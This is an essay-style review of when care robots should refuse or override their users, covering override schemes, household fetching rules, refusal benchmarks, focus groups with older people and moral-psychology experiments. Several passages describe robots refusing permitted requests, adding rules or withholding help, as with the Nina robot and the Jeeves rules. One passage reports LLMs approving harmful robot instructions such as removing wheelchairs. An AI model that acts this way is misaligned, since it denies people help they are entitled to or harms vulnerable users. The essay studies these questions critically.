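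A user can override the robot's refusal only if they have the authority to do so and accept liability for what follows. If the robot's objection is ethical, social or legal, the user must also understand that the robot will violate a norm by obeying, and must go through a structured dialogue with the robot. Slavkovik and colleagues leave the details of this dialogue for later work.

This scheme gives users a lot of control over their own lives. In one of its examples, a robot refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic, and the table lets him override the refusal. The man who cannot stand up and wants a whisky would therefore get it after hearing the robot's reasons. This is close to Mill's view that people may argue with a man about his own good but may not force him.

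However, Slavkovik and colleagues are inconsistent about danger to the user. They give the example of a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross the road while a driver is running a red light. Here they write that people should have no choice if the robot would cause direct, serious harm to them or someone else by obeying. Later they argue that users should be able to override a refusal meant to keep them safe.

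Mill's unsafe bridge suggests a way to reconcile the two. The blind man doesn't know about the car and presumably doesn't want to be hit, so the robot should hold him back and tell him. The case is different for a woman who knows that she may fall on a steep path and wants to walk there anyway. But the table does not account for whether the user knows about the danger or has the capacity to accept it. Read literally, it would even allow someone to override a robot's refusal to throw them off a balcony.

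### Frank's burglary under the 2026 scheme

Under this scheme, Frank's robot would at least object. The burglary is feasible, and if the library is empty, it may not put anyone in physical danger. The robot would therefore refuse mainly because the burglary is illegal. Frank could override the refusal if he understood that the burglary was illegal and accepted liability.

The condition about understanding might not stop Frank, because he knows what burglary is. With his failing memory he might forget next week that he had accepted liability, but a robot that checked only his understanding at the time would go ahead. Its record of his acceptance would also be strong evidence against him, which makes the film's argument about wiping the robot's memory more pressing.

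Frank's acceptance of liability does very little to help Jake, the developer whose jewels he steals. Frank is already legally liable for burglary, and he may not have the money to compensate anyone. The library might never recover its antique *Don Quixote*. Liability can deter some people, but two prison sentences did not deter Frank.

Slavkovik and colleagues have a good argument for protecting Jake, though they apply it only to physical safety. They say a user should not be able to override a refusal that protects nearby workers, because the workers cannot consent to the risk or override it themselves. Jake hasn't consented to losing his jewels either, so it would be odd if the rule protected him from injury but not from theft.

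The category of illegal acts is probably too broad. One of the scheme's examples is a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. The passenger has a strong reason, and if the road is empty, nobody else is likely to be harmed. A better table might classify illegal acts by who would be harmed, and let users override a legal objection only when the risk is mainly to themselves or when breaking the law could prevent something much worse. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as much worse, and the robot may have to act before they can.

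### Household rules for fetching things

A simple rule about ownership would have stopped Frank sooner. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest in which teams programmed a robot to fetch things in a simulated home. The household consists of a single mother who works as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contains alcohol, the mother's work papers and her handgun. Seven teams attempted the challenge, but only one submitted a full entry, "Jeeves, the Ethically Designed Interface", which has five rules:

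1. Only the owner of an item can have the robot deliver it to someone.
2. The robot rejects any delivery that would create a hazard.
3. The robot does not deliver alcohol when the mother is out.
4. The person receiving an item must know how to use it without damaging it.
5. The robot rejects a delivery if the item could harm someone near the person who asked for it.

Frank owns neither the *Don Quixote* nor the jewels, so under the first rule the robot would refuse to fetch them even if he accepted liability. The rules are also easy to explain to a visitor, unlike a table of thresholds.

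But rules this simple lead to many unnecessary refusals. If the daughter asks the robot to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, the robot refuses, because chocolate is bad for dogs. In a care home, the same rule could stop it from serving cake to anyone in the lounge while a resident with diabetes was there. A member of staff would hand out the cake and keep an eye on that resident, or ask whether she wanted a slice.

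The team also assumed that the robot acts as an extension of the mother and does only what she would accept. That is reasonable in a house with a baby and a handgun, but if Frank's son Hunter took the mother's place because he had paid for the robot, Frank would have to live by his son's rules in his own home. Eleven judges assessed the entry, and the organisers also invited public comment because people disagree about what a robot should do at home.

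### When disobedience helps the person giving orders

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats a command as evidence of what a person wants, whereas the rules above all treat it as something to accept or reject. In the paper's model, the robot's only aim is to satisfy a woman's preferences, which she knows and the robot does not. At each step she gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else.

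If the person giving orders is perfectly rational, every order names the best action for her, so the robot cannot improve on it by disobeying. The model represents human error by making the probability of an order *o* proportional to exp(*Q*(*o*)/*β*), where *Q*(*o*) is how good the result would be for her and *β* is how error-prone she is. She almost always gives the best order when *β* is close to zero, and her orders are nearly random when it is large. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than big ones.

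A robot that knows this can use all her past orders to estimate what she wants, and act on the estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of her is right, it can do better on average than a robot that always obeys, but only by disobeying some of her orders.

Suppose a woman orders a hot drink every evening. She wants decaf so that she can sleep, but one time in ten she says "coffee" by mistake. A robot that always obeys brings the right drink nine times out of ten. A second robot starts with her error rate but no information about which drink she prefers. If she orders decaf on the first nine evenings and coffee on the tenth, the odds that she prefers decaf are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one. The second robot therefore brings decaf on the tenth evening too, which is better for her if she misspoke.

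Now suppose she ordered coffee on the tenth evening because she wanted to stay up and phone her sister in Australia. The robot's model includes only a fixed preference for one drink or the other, so it can't account for her wanting to stay awake. It treats her order as a mistake and confidently brings the wrong drink. More evenings of ordering decaf would make it even more confident that she prefers decaf. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model leaves out things a person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys.

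"Should Robots Be Obedient?" suggests that the robot should check its model of the person's preferences against their early orders. If the model implies that many of those orders were mistakes, it is probably wrong, and the robot should keep obeying. The paper recommends that robots err on the side of obedience.

The robot in the model cannot ask questions. A real one could ask, "Did you mean decaf?", which would take a couple of seconds and work in both versions of the story. The model also treats an order only as evidence of the woman's preferences. If she wants her orders followed even when they are mistaken, designers have to add that preference to the model.

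### A benchmark for refusing politely

A robot that refuses a command may keep someone safe but annoy them so much that they stop using it. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) uses a simulation to measure both effects. A simulated person gives a robot commands, some of them dangerous, and the robot sees an uncertain estimate of the danger along with the person's mood and level of trust. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse. It can refuse plainly or with an explanation, and the explanation can also express concern or offer a safer option.

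Kuzmenko and Shvai tested how people react to such refusals by showing 54 participants ten written scenarios set in places such as hospitals, warehouses and offices. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either lifts the crate, says it is worried that somebody could get hurt, or offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rated their trust in the robot on a scale from 1 to 7. Robots that complied averaged 2.84, those that refused and expressed concern averaged 6.11, and those that refused and offered an alternative averaged 6.20. Participants judged the robots that offered an alternative safest and those that expressed concern most empathic.

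Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. Safety carried the most weight, followed by completing the task and then social factors such as trust. They measured how often a robot obeyed a dangerous command and caused harm. A robot that always obeyed caused harm 70.2% of the time, and one that refused whenever the estimated danger passed a fixed limit caused harm 25.8% of the time. All four main training methods brought the rate below 2% when the robots dealt with the kinds of simulated people they had trained with.

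When the robots dealt with unfamiliar personalities and less reliable information, the rate of harm rose to between 8.3% and 11.4%, and refusals per session rose from around 15 to between 25 and 31. The method that blocks certain actions when the danger seems high had the lowest rate of harm but refused most often. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that this method eliminates unsafe compliance, but they report rates of 1.3% in familiar conditions and 8.3% in unfamiliar ones.

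When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the basic robot's options to ask questions and propose alternatives, harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robot became much worse at telling when to refuse. This is some evidence for designing a care robot to say "Shall I bring you a chair first?" instead of flatly refusing.

The benchmark is less informative about autonomy. The participants' average age was 22, most lived in Ukraine, and all ten scenarios involved a clearly risky request. The rewards contain no term for a person's right to take risks with their own life, so a robot could score well while refusing every request for whisky it classed as dangerous. Measuring trust doesn't adequately protect that right, because an old man may trust a robot that overrules him. Before anyone uses such a system in a care home, people have to decide which commands count as dangerous and whether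 a resident may accept the danger.

### Language models in charge of robots

Most of these methods assume that designers can list the robot's possible actions. A robot that runs on a large language model can receive almost any instruction, so its designers cannot score each one in advance. Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether several popular models would recognise harmful instructions by describing robot tasks and asking the models whether they were acceptable and feasible.

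Every model tested approved at least one seriously harmful instruction. The models overwhelmingly approved of a robot taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who rely on these aids have compared losing them to having a leg broken. Some models also accepted instructions to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife, or to photograph people in the shower without their consent. In separate tests of discrimination, models labelled some groups untrustworthy, including people described as "mute", but not people described as "able-bodied".

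No robot took anyone's wheelchair in the study, and newer models, which may do better, have since replaced the ones it used. But the result about mobility aids is worrying for care robots because an instruction to take one away can sound ordinary. "Put the walking stick in the cupboard" contains no violent or suspicious words, so the robot has to recognise that its user cannot get out of her chair without the stick.

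Hundt and colleagues call for routine and comprehensive risk assessments before language models control robots. A manufacturer could also add a fixed check, outside the language model, that blocks the robot from moving a mobility aid out of its user's reach. If Matthew told the robot to hide María's walking stick to keep her safely in her chair, the check should stop it. But if María herself asked the robot to put the stick away because she kept tripping over it, the robot should do so, and bring it back when she asked.

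## What older people and carers say in focus groups and interviews

Designers deciding whether a resident may accept a danger can at least ask older people and their carers. ACCOMPANY, the European project for which Sorell and Draper drew up their six values, held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Some consisted of older people, some of professional carers, and some of informal carers (relatives, friends or neighbours who help without pay). In *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2016) wanted to know whether people who had not seen their framework would also put autonomy first.

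Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, list 123 participants:

| | France | Netherlands | UK | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 19 | 10 | 26 | 55 |
| Informal carers | 15 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| Professional carers | 18 | 14 | 6 | 38 |

*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports 122 participants, because it includes one fewer Dutch professional. The older people had to be at least 60, live at home, receive home care and have no cognitive decline, though the researchers made one exception for a 42-year-old Dutch woman whose illness caused similar problems. Most participants had already tried the project's robot, Care-O-bot, or joined earlier discussions about it, but a group of older volunteers in Birmingham saw only a short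 video.

Draper and Sorell each coded 12 transcripts, half from the British groups and half translated, looking for the six values and for anything new. Local researchers coded the other nine in French or Dutch. Nobody counted how many people held each view, so the study is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common their opinions are.

### Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis

The groups discussed four invented people who live alone with a Care-O-bot, which has wheels and an arm.

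Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. Several times a day her robot suggests that they walk to the window. She ignores these suggestions because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling, but she tells her nurse that she is moving more. She also sends the robot to the kitchen alone for bottled water, although the nurse wants her to go with it and let it carry the drink back. She is grateful when it reminds her about her antibiotics but irritated when it reminds her to put her leg up, which she sometimes avoids for the sake of her cat.

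Frank, who is 89, has a monthly call with a childhood friend to talk about fishing, and each call cheers him up for days. His daughter worries that the friend will die. She wants the robot to encourage Frank to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.

Nina, who is 70, has been irritable since a stroke. She is usually polite to her friends, but she shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Her robot withholds its help until she says please and thank you. This infuriates her, and she wants someone to reprogram the robot.

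Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. After one fall he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. They have since taken away his walking sticks so that he will use a frame. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls and to block the poker sites where he often loses money, but Louis objects to both.

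### Fair means and foul

Many participants expected a person, not the robot, to settle these disputes. Older people looked for compromises, such as having Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he disliked it. Informal carers relied on persuasion. Professionals preferred to negotiate, and one suggested letting Marie reschedule her walks around other things she wanted to do.

The groups differed more over what should happen if talking failed. Older people tended to think their own wishes should then prevail, and informal carers accepted that they might have to give in. Professionals agreed they could not force anyone but made fewer concessions. One professional in Hertfordshire would tell Louis that carers could not go on supporting him at home unless he accepted the fall alerts. Professionals have some reason to be firm, since they must divide their time fairly among many clients. But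 Louis has little bargaining power if he would otherwise have to leave his home.

Participants respected autonomy but also tolerated tricks. One suggested that Frank's daughter could pretend to press the wrong button, so that he would seem to come across the forum by accident. Draper and colleagues report that all the groups generally accepted persuading him by "fair means or foul". They call this pressure soft paternalism because Frank can resist it, but on Feinberg's definition it is hard paternalism, because he is competent, knows what his daughter is offering and has refused. So if participants tell a designer that an older person's "no" should mean no, the designer needs to ask whether they would also let somebody work around it.

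All the groups saw persuasion as a human skill that robots lacked. That was fair for a robot that could do little more than invite Marie to the window, but it is no longer true of robots with language models. Some participants worried that a tireless robot might wear Marie down, which they regarded as coercion, and they might feel the same about one that argued well.

Carers expected older people to resist the robot. One Dutch informal carer predicted that their father would say "switch that device off". The older participants had some misgivings but did not object to having a robot in the house. However, they had volunteered for a robotics project, so they may have been keener on robots than most people their age.

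### Whether Marie's robot may refuse to fetch water

Bedaf and colleagues found that most of the older people wanted Marie to stay in control, even of decisions that were bad for her health. One participant in Birmingham said that any adult had the right not to put up with nagging. Informal carers and professionals mostly agreed, as long as the person was mentally able.

If an obedient robot always fetches Marie's water, she may lose the ability to fetch it herself and eventually need more care than a robot can give. Professionals recognised this problem from clients who said they paid carers to do things for them. One French care worker would reply that clients were paying for help in doing things themselves. Bedaf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that potential users may prefer autonomy to long-term independence, in which case programming a robot to resist commands would be unacceptable.

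The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Bedaf and colleagues report that independence did not come up in any of the older people's groups, although they later write that every group discussed the conflict between independence and autonomy. If the older people never mentioned independence, they may not have weighed it. It could also be dangerous for the robot to refuse to fetch the water. Older participants in Birmingham feared that Marie would become dehydrated, and an informal carer pointed out that she might be unable to get up. Respect for her wishes and concern for her immediate safety were both reasons to prefer an obedient robot, so it is hard to tell which persuaded people.

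Participants generally welcomed reminders to take prescribed medicine, as long as the robot did not interrupt an exciting film. They were less sure that it should press people to exercise, drink less or give up smoking, since other adults are free to take those risks. But an older participant in Hertfordshire, who had spent four months in a chair, wanted Marie's robot to be more forthright, because people need a lot of persuasion to get up when they know it will hurt. Another participant, in Birmingham, objected that the robot would not detect whether Marie was in more pain than usual or had a hangover.

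Friendly coaxing can be patronising too, according to Draper and Sorell. If a woman avoids the park because she is afraid of tripping, an offer to walk arm in arm with her addresses her reason, but it wouldn't address a dislike of walking in the rain. Marie stays in her chair because she is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable. A robot that walks beside her might ease her fear without making the walk more comfortable.

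### What people agree to when they accept a robot

Some of the older people also thought that Marie had given up part of her freedom by accepting the robot. A Dutch participant said that people who choose to have "that thing" at home must accept what it does. A French participant compared ignoring the robot to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. Some informal carers said they would take the robot away from a user who ignored it and give it to someone else.

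This argument works only if Marie had a real choice. One older participant in Hertfordshire made this point, assuming that nobody had told Marie to take the robot or go into care. But an informal carer, also in Hertfordshire, proposed that users should sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home. Hunter gives his father the same choice in *Robot & Frank*, and a signature obtained this way is poor evidence of consent to daily prompting. The comparison with a doctor has a different weakness, because a patient who decides against the tablets her doctor advises is not reminded about them at home.

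Draper and Sorell think it is reasonable to hold users to an agreement under certain conditions. The provider should explain what the robot can do, ask the user which functions would be useful, and tell her how she can refuse or stop cooperating. She might try living with the robot, and then without it. If she later kept ignoring the robot, she would see the evidence and discuss it at an interview before anyone took the robot away. The interview might show that the problem was the agreement itself. This is a decent procedure for an expensive, publicly funded machine, although the user would still face the threat of losing it.

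### Louis on the floor

Louis got much less support than Marie. The predominant feeling in all the groups was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Most participants would give him time to get up first, and one Dutch professional suggested ten minutes. Louis could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it called, but he could not turn the alerts off completely. The participants did not agree on a maximum delay and were vague about when he would come to harm.

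Draper and Sorell took this as a sign that safety might matter more than they had thought. Participants found it odd that a robot carer could be present and not call for help, and some pictured a person standing by and doing nothing. This image helps explain their strong feelings, but it doesn't justify overriding Louis, who has told the robot what he wants. A better argument is that his daughters-in-law had to look after him for several days when he was ill, and some participants in every type of group thought he owed them something in return. If he does, the alerts are partly for the family's benefit.

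Participants gave Louis more freedom over his poker. Many said the money was his to lose, and professionals usually agreed as long as he had mental capacity. Some professionals suspected the family of protecting its inheritance. Jenkins and Draper report that older people thought this motive might be legitimate. But the older people they quote were talking about debts the children would have to deal with, which are a much better reason to intervene than a smaller inheritance.

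Other participants avoided the question by giving the robot a role. One Birmingham participant said that a nurse would not suggest a game of poker, so a robot acting as a nurse should not either. Louis could still gamble some other way. Participants who wanted the robot to obey tended to describe it as a servant or a machine. Draper and colleagues therefore suggest giving each robot one clearly defined role, even if a person then needs several simpler robots. This would make a robot's behaviour easier to predict, but someone would still have to decide whether Louis's robot should act as a servant or a nurse.

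Participants also had firm ideas about which relatives should be in charge. Some in every type of group wanted Louis's sons to deal with him, although his daughters-in-law brought his food, helped with his cleaning and did his laundry. A few gave practical reasons, such as the difficulty of lifting a man who has fallen naked in the shower. Others thought his own children had more right to be in charge. Many thought medical staff, not relatives, should decide between the sticks and the frame. A manufacturer that automatically gives control of the robot to whoever does most of the caring would violate a social norm that some of these people took for granted.

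Informal carers and professionals gave less weight to the wishes of people with cognitive impairments. A French professional said that clients were free to do what they wanted at home while they were "in full possession of their mental faculties". Under English law, by contrast, mental capacity is assessed separately for each decision.

### Nina and the word "please"

Nina's robot enforces a social norm, and participants disagreed about it more openly than about the other robots. *Using robots to modify the demanding or impolite behavior of older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) reports responses ranging from outright disagreement to approval of the programming as a means to an end. A Dutch professional said that nobody should use a robot to change an adult woman's behaviour. A participant in Birmingham thought it dreadful to program a machine not to help her. Some thought it made no sense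 to talk about being rude to a machine. More generally, participants disliked attempts to change what Nina was like as a person.

One argument in the robot's favour is that Nina's rudeness hurts other people and may eventually hurt her. A participant who had lived in retirement flats for 24 years recalled a neighbour whose carers left because she was so rude to them. Nina has already lost two cleaners, and better manners might help her keep the next one. Draper and Sorell compare the robot's programming to the discomforts of rehabilitation and conclude that it may be acceptable if it promotes rehabilitation and independence.

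The comparison doesn't fit Nina very well. A physiotherapist helps a patient regain an ability, but Nina can already be polite, as her friends know. She might learn to say please to the robot but still shout at her daughter, and a focus group can't find out whether she would. Her daughter could also say that she will go home if Nina starts shouting, and unlike the robot, she would have her own reason for setting that condition. If Nina needs the robot's help to eat or move around, withholding it is a heavy penalty for bad manners.

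### Using the robot to check on patients and carers

Older people raised few objections to a robot passing health information to nurses and doctors, and some said there would otherwise be little point in having the robot. They were more divided about sharing information with relatives. One Hertfordshire participant thought Louis's daughters-in-law should hear about falls he could not get up from, but not about medical or very personal matters. Others disliked the monitoring altogether. A Birmingham participant called it "Big Brother-ish" to catch Marie lying about her walks.

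Professionals disagreed about how to use the robot's records. One in the Netherlands liked that patients could not cheat. One in Hertfordshire would rather go through a printout with Marie than have the robot announce that she had ignored it three times. Draper and Sorell argue that nurses should get Marie's consent before checking her account against the robot's data. They think she should not lose the freedom to mislead her nurses, which patients without robots have, just because she needs help at home.

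Some professionals were uneasy that the robot could watch them too. A Dutch carer said that somebody could program it "to turn against me". Draper and colleagues reply that carers should not be allowed to object for this reason, because monitoring may protect vulnerable people from bad care. Jenkins and Draper warn that an older person who knows the robot is checking her carer may lose faith in the carer. They also worry that relatives will resent a robot that takes over their job of noticing how the older person is, and may help less as a result.

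If an older person can switch off the robot's monitoring to have a private conversation, an abusive carer can bully her into switching it off, so the monitoring may fail to protect her when she most needs it. Draper and Sorell acknowledge this risk but note that she might be no worse off than without a robot.

### Fears of a nagging robot in Australia

Australian interviews suggest that older people care about keeping their abilities. For *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues visited 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone and needed little help. They showed each person one-minute videos of three companion robots: ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot; Vector, a toy-like vehicle; and Biscuit, a furry robot dog.

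Several participants feared that a robot's help would make them lazy or dull. Lisa, 68, said that ElliQ would shrink people's brains. Jerry, 78, did odd jobs for a café to get out of the house, and he did not want a device to switch his lights on and off. These participants treated independence as their own reason to turn down help, which does not mean they would want a robot to refuse their requests. Jerry can work the light switch himself, so if he asks a robot to do it one evening, he has presumably decided that he would rather sit down.

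Many also disliked the way ElliQ started conversations and made suggestions. Brianne, 74, said she might want to take an axe to it if it kept telling her what to do. She liked Biscuit because she could be in charge. Sarah, 66, worried about losing control but said she would buy a robot like ElliQ. Beth, 80, who was lonely, thought it would break the silence of the day. Coghlan and colleagues found that ElliQ seemed most off-putting to people who found human company tiring, so a single setting for how often a robot speaks is unlikely to suit everyone.

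They propose that a robot should remind people to take medicine only when they have forgotten, and teach them ways to remember. Draper and Sorell also see an advantage in waiting to remind the user, because it gives her a chance to remember for herself. The drawback is that the robot has to watch whether she takes the tablet.

A robot can also embarrass its user. Carmen, 82, imagined a visitor finding her talking to a machine and concluding that she was losing her mind and should move out. Stephanie, 74, called Vector a patronising children's toy and was angry at what Biscuit, the robot dog, implied about older people. Both women were reacting to short, flattering videos. Everyone also saw Biscuit last, so some of the praise for the obedient dog may have been a reaction to ElliQ.

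### A refused therapy session in Switzerland

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy and walk them there. They interviewed five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders at one Swiss home. Participants said what mattered to them at each stage of the robot's work, then chose the three most important values from 14 cards.

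All the groups agreed that a resident who refused therapy should have the final say. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals. Zhong and Schmiedel treat the notification as a compromise that lets staff intervene when necessary. But the resident may then have to repeat her refusal to a person who is harder to refuse, and the compromise respects her decision only if the staff also accept it.

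Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone, but a caregiver said that some residents could not assess the danger and that safety came first. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff. This resembles the ACCOMPANY participants' rule for falls, because the robot would not restrain anyone but would report the matter.

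The groups also had different ideas of respect. Residents wanted others to accept their decisions, while two of the three relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority because residents might not follow it otherwise. Professional staff sometimes disagree with each other too. Zhong and Schmiedel describe earlier research by Kim and colleagues about a robot that monitored a bathroom for falls. Medical staff favoured respecting an older person's request to stop filming, but caregivers thought they needed to keep watching to do their job.

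Participants in the Swiss study mentioned autonomy less often than competence, trust or safety. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest this is because autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered at every stage. The number of mentions is therefore a poor guide to which value should take priority when two conflict.

None of these studies settles who should control the robot. In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) want roboticists to discuss four questions with users: who owns the robot, whether it is safe and how anyone can know, whom its makers build it for and with, and why anyone should use a robot at all. The questions came from three workshops in Cambridge about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The 22 participants were visitors to a science festival, women at a computing conference and a few humanities and social science researchers.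 Of the 14 who gave their age, 13 were 35 or younger, so the workshops are weak evidence of what older people want.

Their question about ownership still applies to Louis, because the scenario doesn't specify who paid for his robot. If his sons bought it, they might feel entitled to choose its settings, but buying it would not give them a right to information about him.

### What a discussion cannot show

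In all these studies, people were judging robots they did not live with. People can explain their values in a discussion, but they often predict their own behaviour badly. A woman who tells a focus group that she would welcome reminders might get used to hearing the same one every morning for a month, or she might unplug the robot. A man who wants alerts for Louis might turn off his own after the first false alarm.

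Draper and Sorell wrote the ACCOMPANY scenarios to bring their six values into conflict, and they admit that this almost certainly biased the results, so it is not very surprising that participants used those values and added no new ones. Participants also filled gaps in the stories, so those who assumed that Marie had agreed to the robot's prompts were judging a different case from those who did not.

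Bedaf and colleagues' view that their participants can represent the general population is hard to accept, because the participants had volunteered, 79% of them were women, and in some groups one speaker dominated the discussion.

Excluding older people with cognitive decline is a more serious problem, and it conflicts with the project's own description of its target user, whose memory was starting to decline. Conflicts with a care robot are hardest to resolve when someone's understanding is in doubt, as when a woman insists on walking back to her room alone but may not be able to find it. The older participants who defended Marie's freedom were also defending their own, but no one with dementia was there to respond when carers said that people with dementia should have less say. Zhong and Schmiedel included only five nursing-home residents, and reported their sex but not their diagnoses.

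## Experiments on robots that insist, refuse or give odd instructions

When people in a focus group object to a robot that insists, it is hard to tell whether they dislike the insisting or the robot itself. Experimenters can separate the two by showing different people versions of a story that differ in only one detail.

### A nurse ordered to use force

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, wrote a story set in a Finnish hospital in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has ordered a nurse called Lena to make sure the patient takes it, although Lena knows the medicine is not absolutely necessary. Lena either forces the patient to take it or disobeys and leaves the patient alone. Lena is an experienced human nurse in half the versions and an advanced robot in the other half. Participants rated ten statements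 about Lena's action, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. Their average answer gave an approval score from 1 to 7.

The robot nurse scored lower than the human nurse for using force, but the two usually scored about the same for respecting the refusal. Laakasuo and colleagues then ran three more experiments, each adding a detail that might explain the gap.

| Participants | Extra detail that varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
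|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | None | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | 1.44 for both kinds of doctor together |

Laakasuo and colleagues report 2,150 participants in total, but these four analyses cover 1,883. The 1.44 figure may be the sum of two gaps, one for each kind of doctor, because the statistics published with it fit an average gap about half that size.

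The gap in approval remained when colleagues in the story praised the robot's precision, so people did not mark it down just because they assumed it was bad at its job. Participants approved less of both nurses if the patient died, although nothing in the story linked the death to the medicine. The robot still scored lower than the human for using force. Replacing the human doctor with an AI did not make participants harsher towards the robot, and they gave their highest approval to a robot that disobeyed an AI doctor.

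The gap is consistent but modest. The combination of who the nurse was and what the nurse did explained 2% to 6% of the variation in scores, with other factors set aside. In the second experiment, the nurse's competence explained 20%. Participants preferred an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor and a competent one to disobey, but they wanted the robot to leave the patient alone whether or not it was competent.

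Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as autonomy. But in their story, the nurse who disobeys always respects the patient's refusal, so participants may only have wanted the robot to leave the patient alone. A story in which the doctor accepts the refusal and the robot uses force anyway would help to separate these explanations. The wording may also have biased participants against the robot, since the human nurse "decides" and the robot "calculates". And because the story doesn't mention whether the patient has decision-making capacity, participants may have imagined very different patients.

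Laakasuo and colleagues also read the version with the forceful robot to 30 care-home residents aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot about the robot. Residents who could still do most things for themselves felt most threatened. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some residents thought that would be worse, because a person would know what they were doing. Others preferred a human, who could at least ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient. A robot with a language model could now pass that question on to the doctor, who would still have to answer it.

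### Insisting without force

Researchers in Lisbon tested a milder story on 524 people from Brazil and Portugal. In the story, a woman who receives care at home and has no cognitive problems refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A human nurse or a robot tells her either how the medicine would benefit her or how missing it would harm her. The nurse or robot then either respects her decision or tells her that she will have to take the medicine. Nobody forces her to take it in the story.

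Participants again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, with an average approval of 5.16 out of 7 against 4.54 for the one who insisted. But they judged the robot no more harshly than the human for insisting. They did hold the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30). Perhaps people judge a robot more harshly than a human only when it uses force, but the comparison with the Finnish experiments is loose because the country, the setting and the patient also differed.

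They also thought the insistent nurse or robot was much less warm, but slightly more competent and more trustworthy. Trust is therefore a poor guide to whether a robot respects its user's choices. Insisting increased trust only when the nurse or robot described the benefits of taking the medicine, not the harm of missing it.

### Turning off life support

The gap between humans and robots also appears in decisions about death. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most concern a man who has been in a coma for five years after an accident and is very unlikely to wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on.

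The robot doctor scored 0.76 points lower than the human doctor for turning off the life support among 628 English speakers, and 0.52 lower among 301 Czech speakers. Neither group rated the two differently for keeping the man alive. Participants generally preferred to turn the life support off, so the robot doctor lost approval for the more popular decision. This is odd because the robot nurse lost approval for the less popular one. One explanation is that people want a human to take the more drastic step, whether or not they favour it.

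Three further experiments added an adviser who recommended turning the machine off. Approval was highest when the adviser and the doctor were both human and lowest when both were machines. Approval was in between when a human doctor acted on an AI's advice, so having a person make the final decision did not fully remove objections.

The gap changed when the story described the doctor's competence. A competent robot scored about the same as a competent human for turning off the life support, but 0.47 lower than the human for keeping it on. The similar scores for turning it off count against the idea that people want only humans to take drastic steps. They also differ from the results of the nurse experiments, in which a competent robot still scored lower for using force.

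According to the summary of the euthanasia experiments, the gap also disappears in active euthanasia, when a conscious patient asks to die. The evidence for this is weak. In the experiment on this, 830 people read about a terminally ill patient who could not breathe properly and repeatedly asked for help. The doctor withheld a respirator, removed one, gave pain relief that proved fatal, or deliberately ended the patient's life with drugs. The robot scored significantly lower in every case except removing the respirator, where it scored 0.29 lower, a difference that chance could explain. In the first analysis, the gap did not vary significantly between the four treatments. Laakasuo and colleagues then dropped one of the six statements in their approval score because responses to it followed a different pattern from the rest. They call all eight experiments exploratory because none of their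 hypotheses held consistently.

The last experiment tested whether people would accept an AI doctor more readily if it could explain how it reached its decision. Being able to explain raised approval by only 0.21 points, about as much as making the AI 12 percentage points more accurate. However, the explanations described methods such as decision trees, whereas the Finnish resident who wanted a nurse to question the doctor was asking why a particular patient needed a particular medicine.

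### Emma's drink and the owner of the robot

In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled people about much more ordinary requests, made to care robots by two invented patients. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who can no longer fetch things for herself, and she asks her robot for a drink although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, 42, who is severely obese and has lost the use of his right side after a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

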